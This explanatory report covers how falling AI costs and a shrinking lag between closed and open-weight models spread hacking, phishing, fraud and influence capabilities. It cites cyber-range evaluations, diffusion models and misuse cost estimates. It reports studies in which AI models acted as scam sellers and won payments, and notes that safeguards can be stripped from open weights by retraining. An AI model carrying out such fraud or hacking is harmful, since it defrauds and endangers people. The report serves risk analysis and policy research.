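# How falling AI costs affect misuse and the spread of dangerous capabilities

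## The argument that cheap AI spreads dangerous capabilities

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or running frauds. Who can attempt it depends partly on what capable systems cost. Each year it costs more to build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models in existence at the time, but less to reach a fixed level of capability, such as solving a given set of hacking tasks. So if only a handful of companies can afford to do something dangerous with AI today, many people may be able to afford it within months or a few years.

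According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the cost of training frontier models rises about 3.5-fold a year. The computing power used for training grows faster, about fivefold a year, partly because a dollar spent on AI chips buys roughly 49% more performance each year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of running the top-scoring model on three standard tests also rose, between 3-fold and 18-fold a year.

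The same researchers measured the opposite trend for a fixed score. They multiplied the number of tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill) that each model needed to complete a test by the cheapest price listed at each date between April 2024 and November 2025. They then estimated how fast this cost fell for models of equal performance. It fell about 5-fold a year on graduate-level science questions and about 12-fold on competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was also close to 5-fold, but it rests on 13 data points, and its margin of error is wide enough to include no decline. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. A dangerous capability is likely to be near the top of the range when it first appears, where prices have fallen fastest.

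The cost of setting a new performance record can rise while the cost of matching an old one falls. If the price of a unit of computation falls tenfold, but the next small gain in performance takes a hundred times more computation, the new record costs ten times what the old one did, while matching the old record costs only a tenth of what it did.

Published estimates of how fast AI prices fall differ widely. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends*, which used data up to early 2025, found falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the milestone, and 40-fold for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. Those figures track the price per token, which overstates the saving because newer "reasoning" models write many more tokens per answer. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason for their lower figures. Epoch AI's later estimate, in *How persistent is the inference cost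 burden?* (2026), is also lower, at "very roughly" 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At the upper rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it costs $500 two years later. Prices for some tasks can fall much faster than average. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that the cheapest way to solve 60% of one set of coding problems cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025. A 5-fold to 10-fold annual fall is a sensible default when nothing else is known about a capability, but the actual rate for any particular capability may be very different.

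### The model of Pilz, Heim and Brown

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put the argument in formal terms. Let i be the money an actor invests in computing power for training. Hardware price performance, f_h, turns dollars into a number of computing operations. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, turns operations into performance p, which could be a model's accuracy on a test set. Putting one function inside the other gives

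p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve with time. Newer chips deliver more operations per dollar, and better training methods get more performance from the same number of operations. The same investment therefore yields more performance each year.

Two consequences follow. The performance effect is that the same investment i buys more capability, for leaders as well as followers. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of capability. Suppose an investment of k dollars just reaches performance level L today. Next year k dollars will reach more than L. Since performance in the model always increases with investment, some sum smaller than k will then be enough for L. Both effects come from the same upward shift in the curve of performance against investment.

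Pilz and colleagues then follow three actors with constant budgets: a large investor that pushes the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance crosses a threshold. At time 0 nobody can train such a model. At time 1 efficiency has improved enough for the large investor to do so, while the other two have better models than before but still fall short. The company reaches Capability X at time 2 and the individual at time 3. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz's shorter account of the work, adds a more dangerous Capability Y, which the large investor already has by the time the company reaches X. Leaders can thus stay ahead indefinitely while others gain every capability the leaders once had alone. Being ahead in AI does not protect a country or company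 from Capability X unless it uses the lead to build defences.

The model makes three simplifying assumptions, which the paper later relaxes: budgets stay constant, every actor benefits equally from efficiency gains, and actors can use only the models they train themselves. In practice, leaders have raised their spending faster than anyone else and keep some of their methods secret, which widens the gap. The gap narrows when performance nears a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leaders little room to improve while everyone else caught up. The third assumption fits misuse worst, because most people who use or misuse AI never train a model.

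For actors who use an already trained model, the relevant price is inference cost, the cost of running the model on a task. Inference is paid for with each task, whereas training is paid for once, before the model can be used. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost as much as $100 million. In practice, an actor has the capability once their budget covers the price of one task multiplied by the number of tasks their plan needs. As that price falls, a plan that needs a single good answer becomes affordable long before one that needs a million.

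Both effects carry over. Gundlach and colleagues found that on competition mathematics, ten cents bought about the same score as a dollar had three months earlier, a clear example of the access effect. Scores at a fixed budget also rose, but on science questions they rose only about half as fast as scores without a spending limit.

Developers increasingly raise performance by letting a model compute for longer on each request, so the same model performs better for users who pay more. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that if this becomes the main source of progress, possessing a model will matter somewhat less, because someone who steals one or downloads one for free must still pay the full cost of running it. Ord makes an exception for misuse that needs very good answers to only a few questions, such as seeking information on chemical or biological weapons. Someone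 with that aim can spend heavily on each question, so more models become good enough for the purpose.

### How a capability becomes cheap

The formal model describes the retraining route, in which a later actor builds a comparable model for less than the pioneer paid. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price. Earlier research estimated that the computation needed for a given performance fell about 3-fold a year, counting only the first and largest stage of training. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, included the later stages and used models from 2023 to 2025. It estimated a yearly fall of 16-fold by one way of averaging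 and about 60-fold by another.

The forum analysis deserves some caution. Its results for separate capability levels ranged from 2-fold to nearly 30,000-fold, and its author's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. A commenter suspected that two inefficiently trained models were driving the result, but when the author reran the numbers without them, the lower average stayed at 16. The rerun does not answer the objection that newer models may be tuned to do well on benchmarks. The rate matters because an actor with one ten-thousandth of the leader's budget would wait more than eight years to match today's frontier if the requirement falls 3-fold a year, but a little over three years if it falls 16-fold.

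Retraining is the only one of these routes that the leader cannot block. As Heim and Pilz point out, capabilities spread this way even when every leading company restricts access to its own models.

Most users experience falling costs as lower prices for AI services. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median price of a million tokens at about $30 in early 2023 and under $0.50 in early 2026, although the most expensive model in its data still cost $150. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms account for the largest part of the recent decline, with smaller contributions from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. When more people use a model through a service, the provider keeps control of it and can still apply safeguards such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring, identity checks and account bans.

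That control ends when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone can download, run and modify such an open-weight model, whereas a closed model is available only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. Once the weights are published, everyone else can use the model without paying to train it, and nobody can undo the publication. Cheap hardware is often enough to run it. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that malicious users can disable a model's safeguards by retraining it on harmful examples, and that it remains uncertain how well newer tamper-resistant designs withstand real attacks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats the benefit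 and the danger as inseparable, since the freedom that lets a poorer country adapt a model to its needs also lets anyone remove its protections. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could run and modify the model in much the same way.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, contributes to all of these routes. Once a frontier model can write out good reasoning, developers can train a smaller, cheaper model to imitate it, then sell access to the small model or publish it. Distillation requires access to the stronger model's outputs, so developers of closed models try to block it. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it sent prompts that triggered its guardrails against distillation to a weaker model without telling users. According to Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, researchers objected, and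 Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. Distilled models tend to be brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so Epoch AI warns that part of the measured fall in cost may be an artefact of how researchers measure capability.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies with a frontier target from policies with a fixed-capability target, a distinction that follows from the two cost trends. A government that wants to know how close anyone is to human-level AI has a frontier target. It can watch the few organisations that own enormous computing clusters, and rising costs keep that group small. A government that wants to stop a novice from using AI to attack a power grid has a fixed-capability target. The help a novice needs stays the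 same while its price falls, so the number of people to watch keeps growing. Export controls might limit who can assemble hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, but they are useless against a person with eight of them in a basement.

Toner compares this with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors need to track only large stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually the traces of uranium in ordinary soil are enough for a bomb, so every owner of a large plot of land comes under suspicion. Controls become both more invasive and less effective. Real nuclear technology did not develop this way, but Toner says that an AI task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

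The interval is still useful because it gives people time to build defences. Toner calls it the adaptation buffer, which runs from when people know a dangerous capability is coming until it is widely available. Pilz and colleagues' "critical period" begins when a developer first discovers the capability. Toner's buffer can begin earlier, with a confident forecast, so better forecasting lengthens it, as does slower spread. Toner judges that the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun in 2025. The buffer's length differs between fields. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in October 2026.

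### The argument and its disputed premises

The case that cheap AI spreads dangerous capabilities has five steps:

1. Dangerous capabilities appear first in frontier models, which few actors can build.
2. The cost of any such capability then falls quickly.
3. As the cost falls, more actors gain the capability, and some of them intend harm.
4. Controls on access then fail, because too many people have the capability or can reproduce it.
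5. Harm therefore rises unless defences improve.

Few people dispute that dangerous capabilities usually appear first at the frontier. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company withheld it from the public and gave access only to selected partners. According to CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, the aim was to let defenders get ahead before others had equivalent models. But there are exceptions, and they leave no adaptation buffer. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues note that such specialised biological tools could aid weapons development without ever having been expensive. A developer can also overlook what its model is able to do until the model is in wide use, or someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models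 already in circulation much better at hacking.

The falling cost of AI is the best-measured step in the argument, but how widely the measurements apply is disputed. The evidence is strong for questions with short, checkable answers, but weaker for long tasks in which a model must plan, use software and recover from its own mistakes. Much hacking resembles these longer tasks. Epoch AI suspects that models below a certain size cannot have strong general abilities of this sort, however well their developers distil them. If so, prices for the most worrying capabilities would stop falling sooner than benchmark trends suggest.

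A lower price gives more people a capability only if price was what kept them out. An attacker may instead lack laboratory skills, materials or a way to collect money from victims, and a cheaper model doesn't directly provide any of these. The argument is strongest for attacks in which the model can carry out most of the steps.

The sharpest disagreement is over access controls. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed keeping dangerous models away from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner accepts most of their reasoning: AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, some people will attempt them, and a single success could be catastrophic. Toner rejects only the conclusion that strict nonproliferation is the sole remedy, because controls on a fixed capability must monitor more and more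 people and become less and less effective. Toner still favours modest delays, and reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, also want a delay of a year or two. The two sides disagree about how long controls can work, which is a narrower dispute than the public debate suggests. Toner is equally critical of supporters of open models who argue that controls would be draconian and ineffective but go no further, since the danger remains after controls fail.

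The last step, from wider access to greater harm, depends on defence. Because of the performance effect, leading developers always have stronger models than those in general circulation, and they could use them to find and fix software flaws before others can exploit those flaws with weaker models. Defence may be harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues observe that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

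Early evidence on harm is mixed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes steep growth in incidents of AI misuse, particularly cyberattacks and sexual abuse material. But Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September 2026 and detected no increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. Both findings can be true, because criminals who switch from older tools to AI add to the count of AI incidents without adding victims. The polls also covered only individuals and a single summer, so they would miss most attacks on companies and could not detect a rise in the risk of a rare catastrophe.

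## How long dangerous capabilities stay restricted

A closed model's safeguards restrict a dangerous capability only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Researchers therefore measure the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. The most detailed measurements are for hacking, where researchers in 2026 estimated the lag at roughly four to seven months.

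### The AI Security Institute's study

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, has tested the hacking ability of frontier models since 2023, and closed models have consistently done best. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives AISI's first estimate of how far open-weight models trail them. AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, because each was a candidate for the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it came out. It then looked for earlier closed models that had done about as well.

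Part of the study used 70 tasks that each test a narrow skill, such as finding flaws in software, working out how a compiled program behaves or breaking encryption. People with a technical background but little security experience can usually solve 18 of them. Another 25 require one to three years of security experience, 19 require three to ten years and 8 require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had about the same success rate as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. This held at all four difficulty levels, so GLM-5.2 lagged by four months. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

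The researchers also used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack without help. The main one, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier even when it was released.

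AISI summed this up as a lag of 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The new estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, whose result on the range implies a lag of more than seven months. Two models are also weak evidence of a trend, especially since the old and new estimates overlap. But GLM-5.2's result matters more, because an attacker needs only the best open model.

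The institute puts more weight on the narrow tasks because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. When a model stalls on a range, the institute also can't tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. The second weakness might not last long, since developers are already working on it for ordinary customers, who also want models that can finish long jobs.

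The open models were cheaper as well:

| What the money bought | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on a range | about $85 (Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2); $1.19 (V4-Pro) |
| One task that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| One task that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time | $12.50 | $0.28 |

V4-Pro's $1.19 run got less far than the $85 run, so it is poor value for anyone who needs the attack to succeed. The prices per task are a fairer comparison because both models in each pair succeeded every time. Per task, V4-Pro cost about one forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 cost about two-fifths as much as Opus 4.6. However, tasks with a perfect success rate are probably among the easier ones, and the saving on hard tasks could be smaller. The figures also use the developers' advertised prices, whereas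 AISI ran the open models through other hosts.

The researchers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than they measured. AISI's results don't support the view of some commentators that open models had already closed the gap, an argument Uren (2026) made in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

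### Why the estimates differ

In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag near the top of AISI's band. That estimate is for a newer model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and uses an index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen security benchmarks. Most of these measure how well a model can construct an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. AISI's narrow tasks cover a wider mix of skills, and its ranges test whether a model can string them together.

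The two estimates also seem to measure the lag from different dates. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) compares "today's best open-weight model" with closed models from six to seven months before, which suggests that the count runs back from October. AISI counts from the open model's release. GLM-5.3 had been available since August, according to *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), so AISI's method would make the lag about two months shorter, or four to five months. The October figure is therefore probably not a sign that the gap widened after July.

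Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, shows how much the counting method can matter. Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded an open model's score on a general index to when the open model's weights came out. This put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days behind. Counting to 3 December instead gives 93 days, although neither model's score had changed. The 64-day figure is the better guide to how long a capability stays restricted, because the 93-day figure measures how dated the best open model is on a given day and grows daily until a better one comes out.

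The lag also depends on which open models a researcher includes. In Raschka's data, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model in December 2026, was 175. The average lag helps describe the industry, but the shortest lag is the relevant one for misuse, because anyone can download the leading open model, whatever country it comes from.

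For AI in general, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the gap at three months and 7 points, so the general lag seemed to grow slightly while AISI saw the lag in hacking shrink. But the scores are too uncertain for a one-month change in the lag to mean much. With the margin of error included, Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored between 148 and 159, and GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored between 155 and 166. Both ranges are wider than the 8-point gap.

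Open models also trail further in some skills than in others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts them about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Even for a single skill, the measured gap depends on the benchmark. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to measure every generation of models with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. For instance, once every leading model gets nearly full marks on an old test, the test can no longer show which model is ahead.

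AISI's study is open to this objection because the institute chose its 70 tasks from a suite of 96 so that it could compare new models with old ones. But when it used all 96 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens for each, the open models still matched the same closed models as before. The four-month figure is therefore less likely to be a result of outdated tasks.

All these counts start when a closed model is released or announced, but Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A developer may therefore have the capability for longer than the measured lag, and it could use the extra time to warn or equip defenders.

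The largest open models need expensive hardware, so publishing their weights doesn't let everyone run them at home. Attackers without that hardware must rent computing power, and the supplier might notice them. Epoch AI found a lag of up to a year for models that run on consumer graphics cards. If the same lag holds for hacking, a capability could spend several months outside its developer's control while still being too demanding for a home computer. However, the finding is about general benchmarks, and small models may do worse on long attacks.

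### What a lag can and cannot predict

A model that matches last winter's frontier models on AISI's cyber ranges can't necessarily break into a well-run company. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and models weren't penalized for setting off alerts. Each attack also began with the model already inside the network. These conditions made attacks easier for open and closed models alike, so they affect estimates of how dangerous the models are more than estimates of the gap between them.

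The lag between frontier and open models could be different in a defended network if staying hidden is a separate skill from finding and exploiting flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, provides some evidence that it is. It reports that average success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% with OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, while average success at evasion rose only from 51% to 52%. When frontier models stop improving at a skill, open models have time to catch up, so a short lag in evasion would be less alarming than a short lag in a skill that is improving fast.

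Results for hacking don't carry over to biology. AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing inferences about other capabilities. The general lag is also a poor guide to biology, because it averages over mathematics, coding and other subjects that may have little to do with growing or altering a pathogen.

Sudden jumps are even harder to predict. AISI's comparison only covered closed models up to February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that the institute had seen. AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second range that no model had solved before in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. GLM-5.2, released two months after both models debuted, stalled about a third of the way through. AISI said the lag of 4 to 7 months it had found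 did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump.

An average lag works as a forecast when progress is steady, because followers can catch up through a few months of ordinary improvement. A sudden jump in capability may depend on a new training method or far more computing power, which followers could take longer to obtain. But they could also catch up faster than usual if the leader's success shows them which approach is worth trying.

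GLM-5.3 was an early test of how long dangerous capabilities stay restricted. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in September that the model is strong at building complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview is. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, and GLM-5.3 came out about four months later, in August. If the two models are equivalent, matching Mythos Preview's jump in capability took no longer than matching ordinary progress.

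GLM-5.3 may have matched Mythos Preview or only the models just before it. Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and their comparison allows for a difference in degree. Epoch AI's index doesn't settle the question either. Six to seven months before mid-October is mid-March to mid-April, which includes both the last weeks before Mythos Preview was announced and the first days after.

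### How much of the catching up is distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, could partly explain how quickly followers catch up. The follower must wait until the stronger model is available, but it skips much of the research. The lag then depends more on how soon and how freely the leader sells access than on how inventive the follower is.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). The six included DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Distillation is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks in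 July 2026.

People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with US models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington regards it as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developments told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their version, because the official's government was making the accusation and people close to the developers may prefer to credit the developers' own work. Neither account includes an estimate of how many months distillation saves.

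Skilled researchers and the falling cost of training are other possible causes. These explanations can all be true at once, and the lag studies can't separate them. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on short tasks than on long attacks. Distillation could explain this gap, since distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. But long attacks may also be harder to learn however a model is trained, or the gap may arise because AISI has so few ranges.

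GLM-5.3 is also hard to interpret. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview, so Z.ai could not simply have bought that model's answers in bulk. This is evidence against the idea that a developer must copy a model to catch up with it. But OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-5.5, which made a comparable jump, since late April, so a developer could have distilled strong hacking ability from that model instead.

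How long future capabilities stay restricted depends partly on how other developers catch up with the leading ones. If they do it mainly by distilling the leaders' models, the leaders can delay them by detecting bulk copying or by keeping their best models private for longer. If they do it mainly through their own skill and cheaper training, those measures will gain little time.

### When open models might match the hardest range

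On 1 December 2026, AISI reported a larger advance in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range*. Both OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones. The designers of earlier ranges had planted a weak path for models to find. Zero Energy has none, so the models had to find routes that its designers had not intended. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

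*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh told all organisations that such progress changes their risk calculation.

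The test was still easier than a real attack on a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In Irregular's separate tests, GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

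Past lags suggest roughly when an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November 2026. If the lag of 4 to 7 months holds, that would happen between mid-March and mid-June 2027. With the longer lags of 2025, it would happen between mid-May and mid-September. The wait could also be shorter, because GPT-6 Astra solved the range too and already shared the top of Epoch AI's general index by 23 October. Counting four months from that date, an open equivalent could arrive in late February.

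May or June 2027, in the later part of the 4-to-7-month band, is the better guess because GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind on ranges and only four months behind on short tasks. This estimate is conditional and could be wrong by months in either direction. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, but its successors succeeded in every completed run, and average lags are a poor guide to jumps like this. GLM-5.3 is the only comparable case so far, and it is unclear whether it fully caught up.

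An open model that matched GPT-6.2 Astra would probably be cheap to use. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 for a little over half the price. The same discount would cut the median cost of solving Zero Energy from $168 to about $90. Many individuals could afford either sum, so for this capability the developer's loss of control would matter more than the lower price.

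## Which misuse is limited by the cost of running a model

A fall in the price of AI matters most to attackers who spend most of their money on AI. Attackers also pay for accounts, equipment and people's time, and many of their attempts fail. The expected cost of one successful misuse is

cost per success = (inference cost per attempt + all other costs per attempt) ÷ probability of success

For example, if each attempt costs $1 in inference and $4 in everything else, and one attempt in a hundred works, a success costs $500 on average.

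When inference gets cheaper, the total cost of an attack falls by the percentage price cut multiplied by inference's share of that cost. A 90% price cut lowers the total by 81% if inference makes up 90% of it, but by only 4.5% if inference makes up 5%. Doubling an attacker's success rate halves the cost per success whatever inference's share is, so a better model can be worth more to an attacker than a cheaper one.

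Inference can also become a larger share of an attacker's costs when a model takes over work that a person used to do, because the attacker saves on wages.

Different kinds of misuse are limited by different resources. High-volume misuse targets many people and includes fraud, targeted phishing, influence campaigns, identifying anonymous writers and mass surveillance. It takes so many model calls that inference can make up most of the cost if little human work remains. Misuse that involves searching for something hidden, such as a software flaw, finds more with more attempts. Other misuse takes only a few queries but depends on scarce materials or skill, as with biological weapons. Someone who spends $100 on queries and $50,000 on equipment and staff would save 0.2% if the model were free.

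### Phishing

Phishing messages trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password, and spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of sending test emails to 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, who expected marketing emails and did not know that the study was about phishing. Of those who received ordinary phishing emails, 12% clicked the link. The figure was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote alone, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct.

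With about 25 people in each group, the study can't show that AI and experts are equally good. But *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested roughly 9,000 employees of one organisation and found AI-written messages at least as effective as human-written ones.

Each automated email cost about 4 cents in AI fees and 1 cent for the web domains used to send it, which works out to 9 cents per click. But few clicks end in a theft. Heiding and colleagues had no good figure for how many do, so they borrowed a median rate of 2.35% from online marketing. They also used an industry estimate of $136 gained per successful attack. On these assumptions, about one AI email in 79 makes money. The table applies the cost formula to their figures, with labour at the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour.

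| Who writes the email | AI cost | Domain cost | Labour cost | Cost per successful theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert (30 minutes) | none | $0.01 | $2.74 | about $215 |
| AI (1 minute of human time) | $0.04 | $0.01 | $0.09 | about $11 |
| AI after a 90% price cut | $0.004 | $0.01 | $0.09 | about $8 |

Replacing the expert with AI lowers the cost per theft by about 95%. Making the model 90% cheaper then saves only a quarter of the remaining cost, because each theft still takes a minute of human time, which costs more than twice as much as the AI. If that minute were paid at the average US wage, the same price cut would save about 6%. If the attacker didn't need that minute, inference would be 80% of the cost and the price cut would save 72%.

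The comparison overstates AI's cost advantage because it counts half an hour of expert labour for every email, although everyone in the experiment's expert group got the same message. Divided among 25 recipients, half an hour of Russian labour costs 11 cents each, which is close to the cost of the AI emails. AI's advantage is therefore greatest when each recipient needs a different message. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) had earlier estimated that a fully automated attack cost 34 cents if tailored and 25 cents if not.

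The attacker must also build the system, which Heiding and colleagues estimate would take 260 hours of skilled work, or $16,120. On the median assumptions, an attacker would need to email 10,213 people to recover that sum and match an ordinary wage. Even if the model were free, they would need to email about 9,960. The true figures are probably higher, since the researchers left out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

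### Fraud

In one common online scam, a seller offers a free item, collects a delivery fee and never delivers. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested ten current models as the seller, with the same model also playing the buyer. Each model had 30 chats with each of four types of buyer, from trusting to guarded. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 chats (61%).

Running both sides of every chat cost $18.12, about 2.5 cents per payment obtained. A real scammer would pay only for the seller's side, which cost less than half a cent per payment with four of the models and about 13 cents with Claude Opus 5.5. The fee was $70, or $35 up front if the buyer hesitated. The simulated buyers were designed to be easy to persuade, so the 61% payment rate is weak evidence of how often real people would pay. But even if real buyers paid a hundred times less often, the model would cost $13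 or less per payment, and under 50 cents with the cheapest models. These cost differences would matter less to a scammer than whether the model complied. Grok 4.7 refused in all 120 of its chats, while Kimi K3 obtained payment in 99.

Longer scams are more sensitive to price. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from romance scams run out of compounds in Southeast Asia. Workers, many of them victims of trafficking, befriend targets by text over weeks or months before managers steer the targets into fake investments. In one division of about 300 people, 87% did this scripted chatting. All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI in late 2024 and 2025 reported daily use of ChatGPT, for example to translate messages or draft replies, but none described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders named cost as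 the main obstacle, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for AI.

This is the best evidence that the price of inference has held back a serious crime, although it rests on insiders' impressions rather than financial accounts. It also shows a limit of the share calculation: a price cut may change nothing while a worker is still cheaper than a model, but the whole operation has a reason to switch once the model is cheaper. If a model cost five times as much as a worker and its price fell 5-fold a year, the two would cost the same after one year.

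A more persuasive model could close the gap sooner. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers text for a week with two partners, without telling them that one was an AI. At the end, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% complied with the AI's request, compared with 18% for the human's. At that ratio, an operator could pay about two and a half times as much per target for the AI as for a human and still pay the same per installation. However, the trial was small, the two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners were university recruits with six hours of training.

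### Influence campaigns

Influence campaigns spread political messages through fake accounts, and for many years people wrote the posts. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates from press reports about Russian operations that a human-written post cost 44 cents in wages. Generating one with a model cost about 1 cent.

At the time, a person would usually have needed to check the model's drafts. Musser therefore compared the cost of writing a post by hand, w/L, with the cost of a usable AI post:

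(w/(αL) + IC) ÷ p

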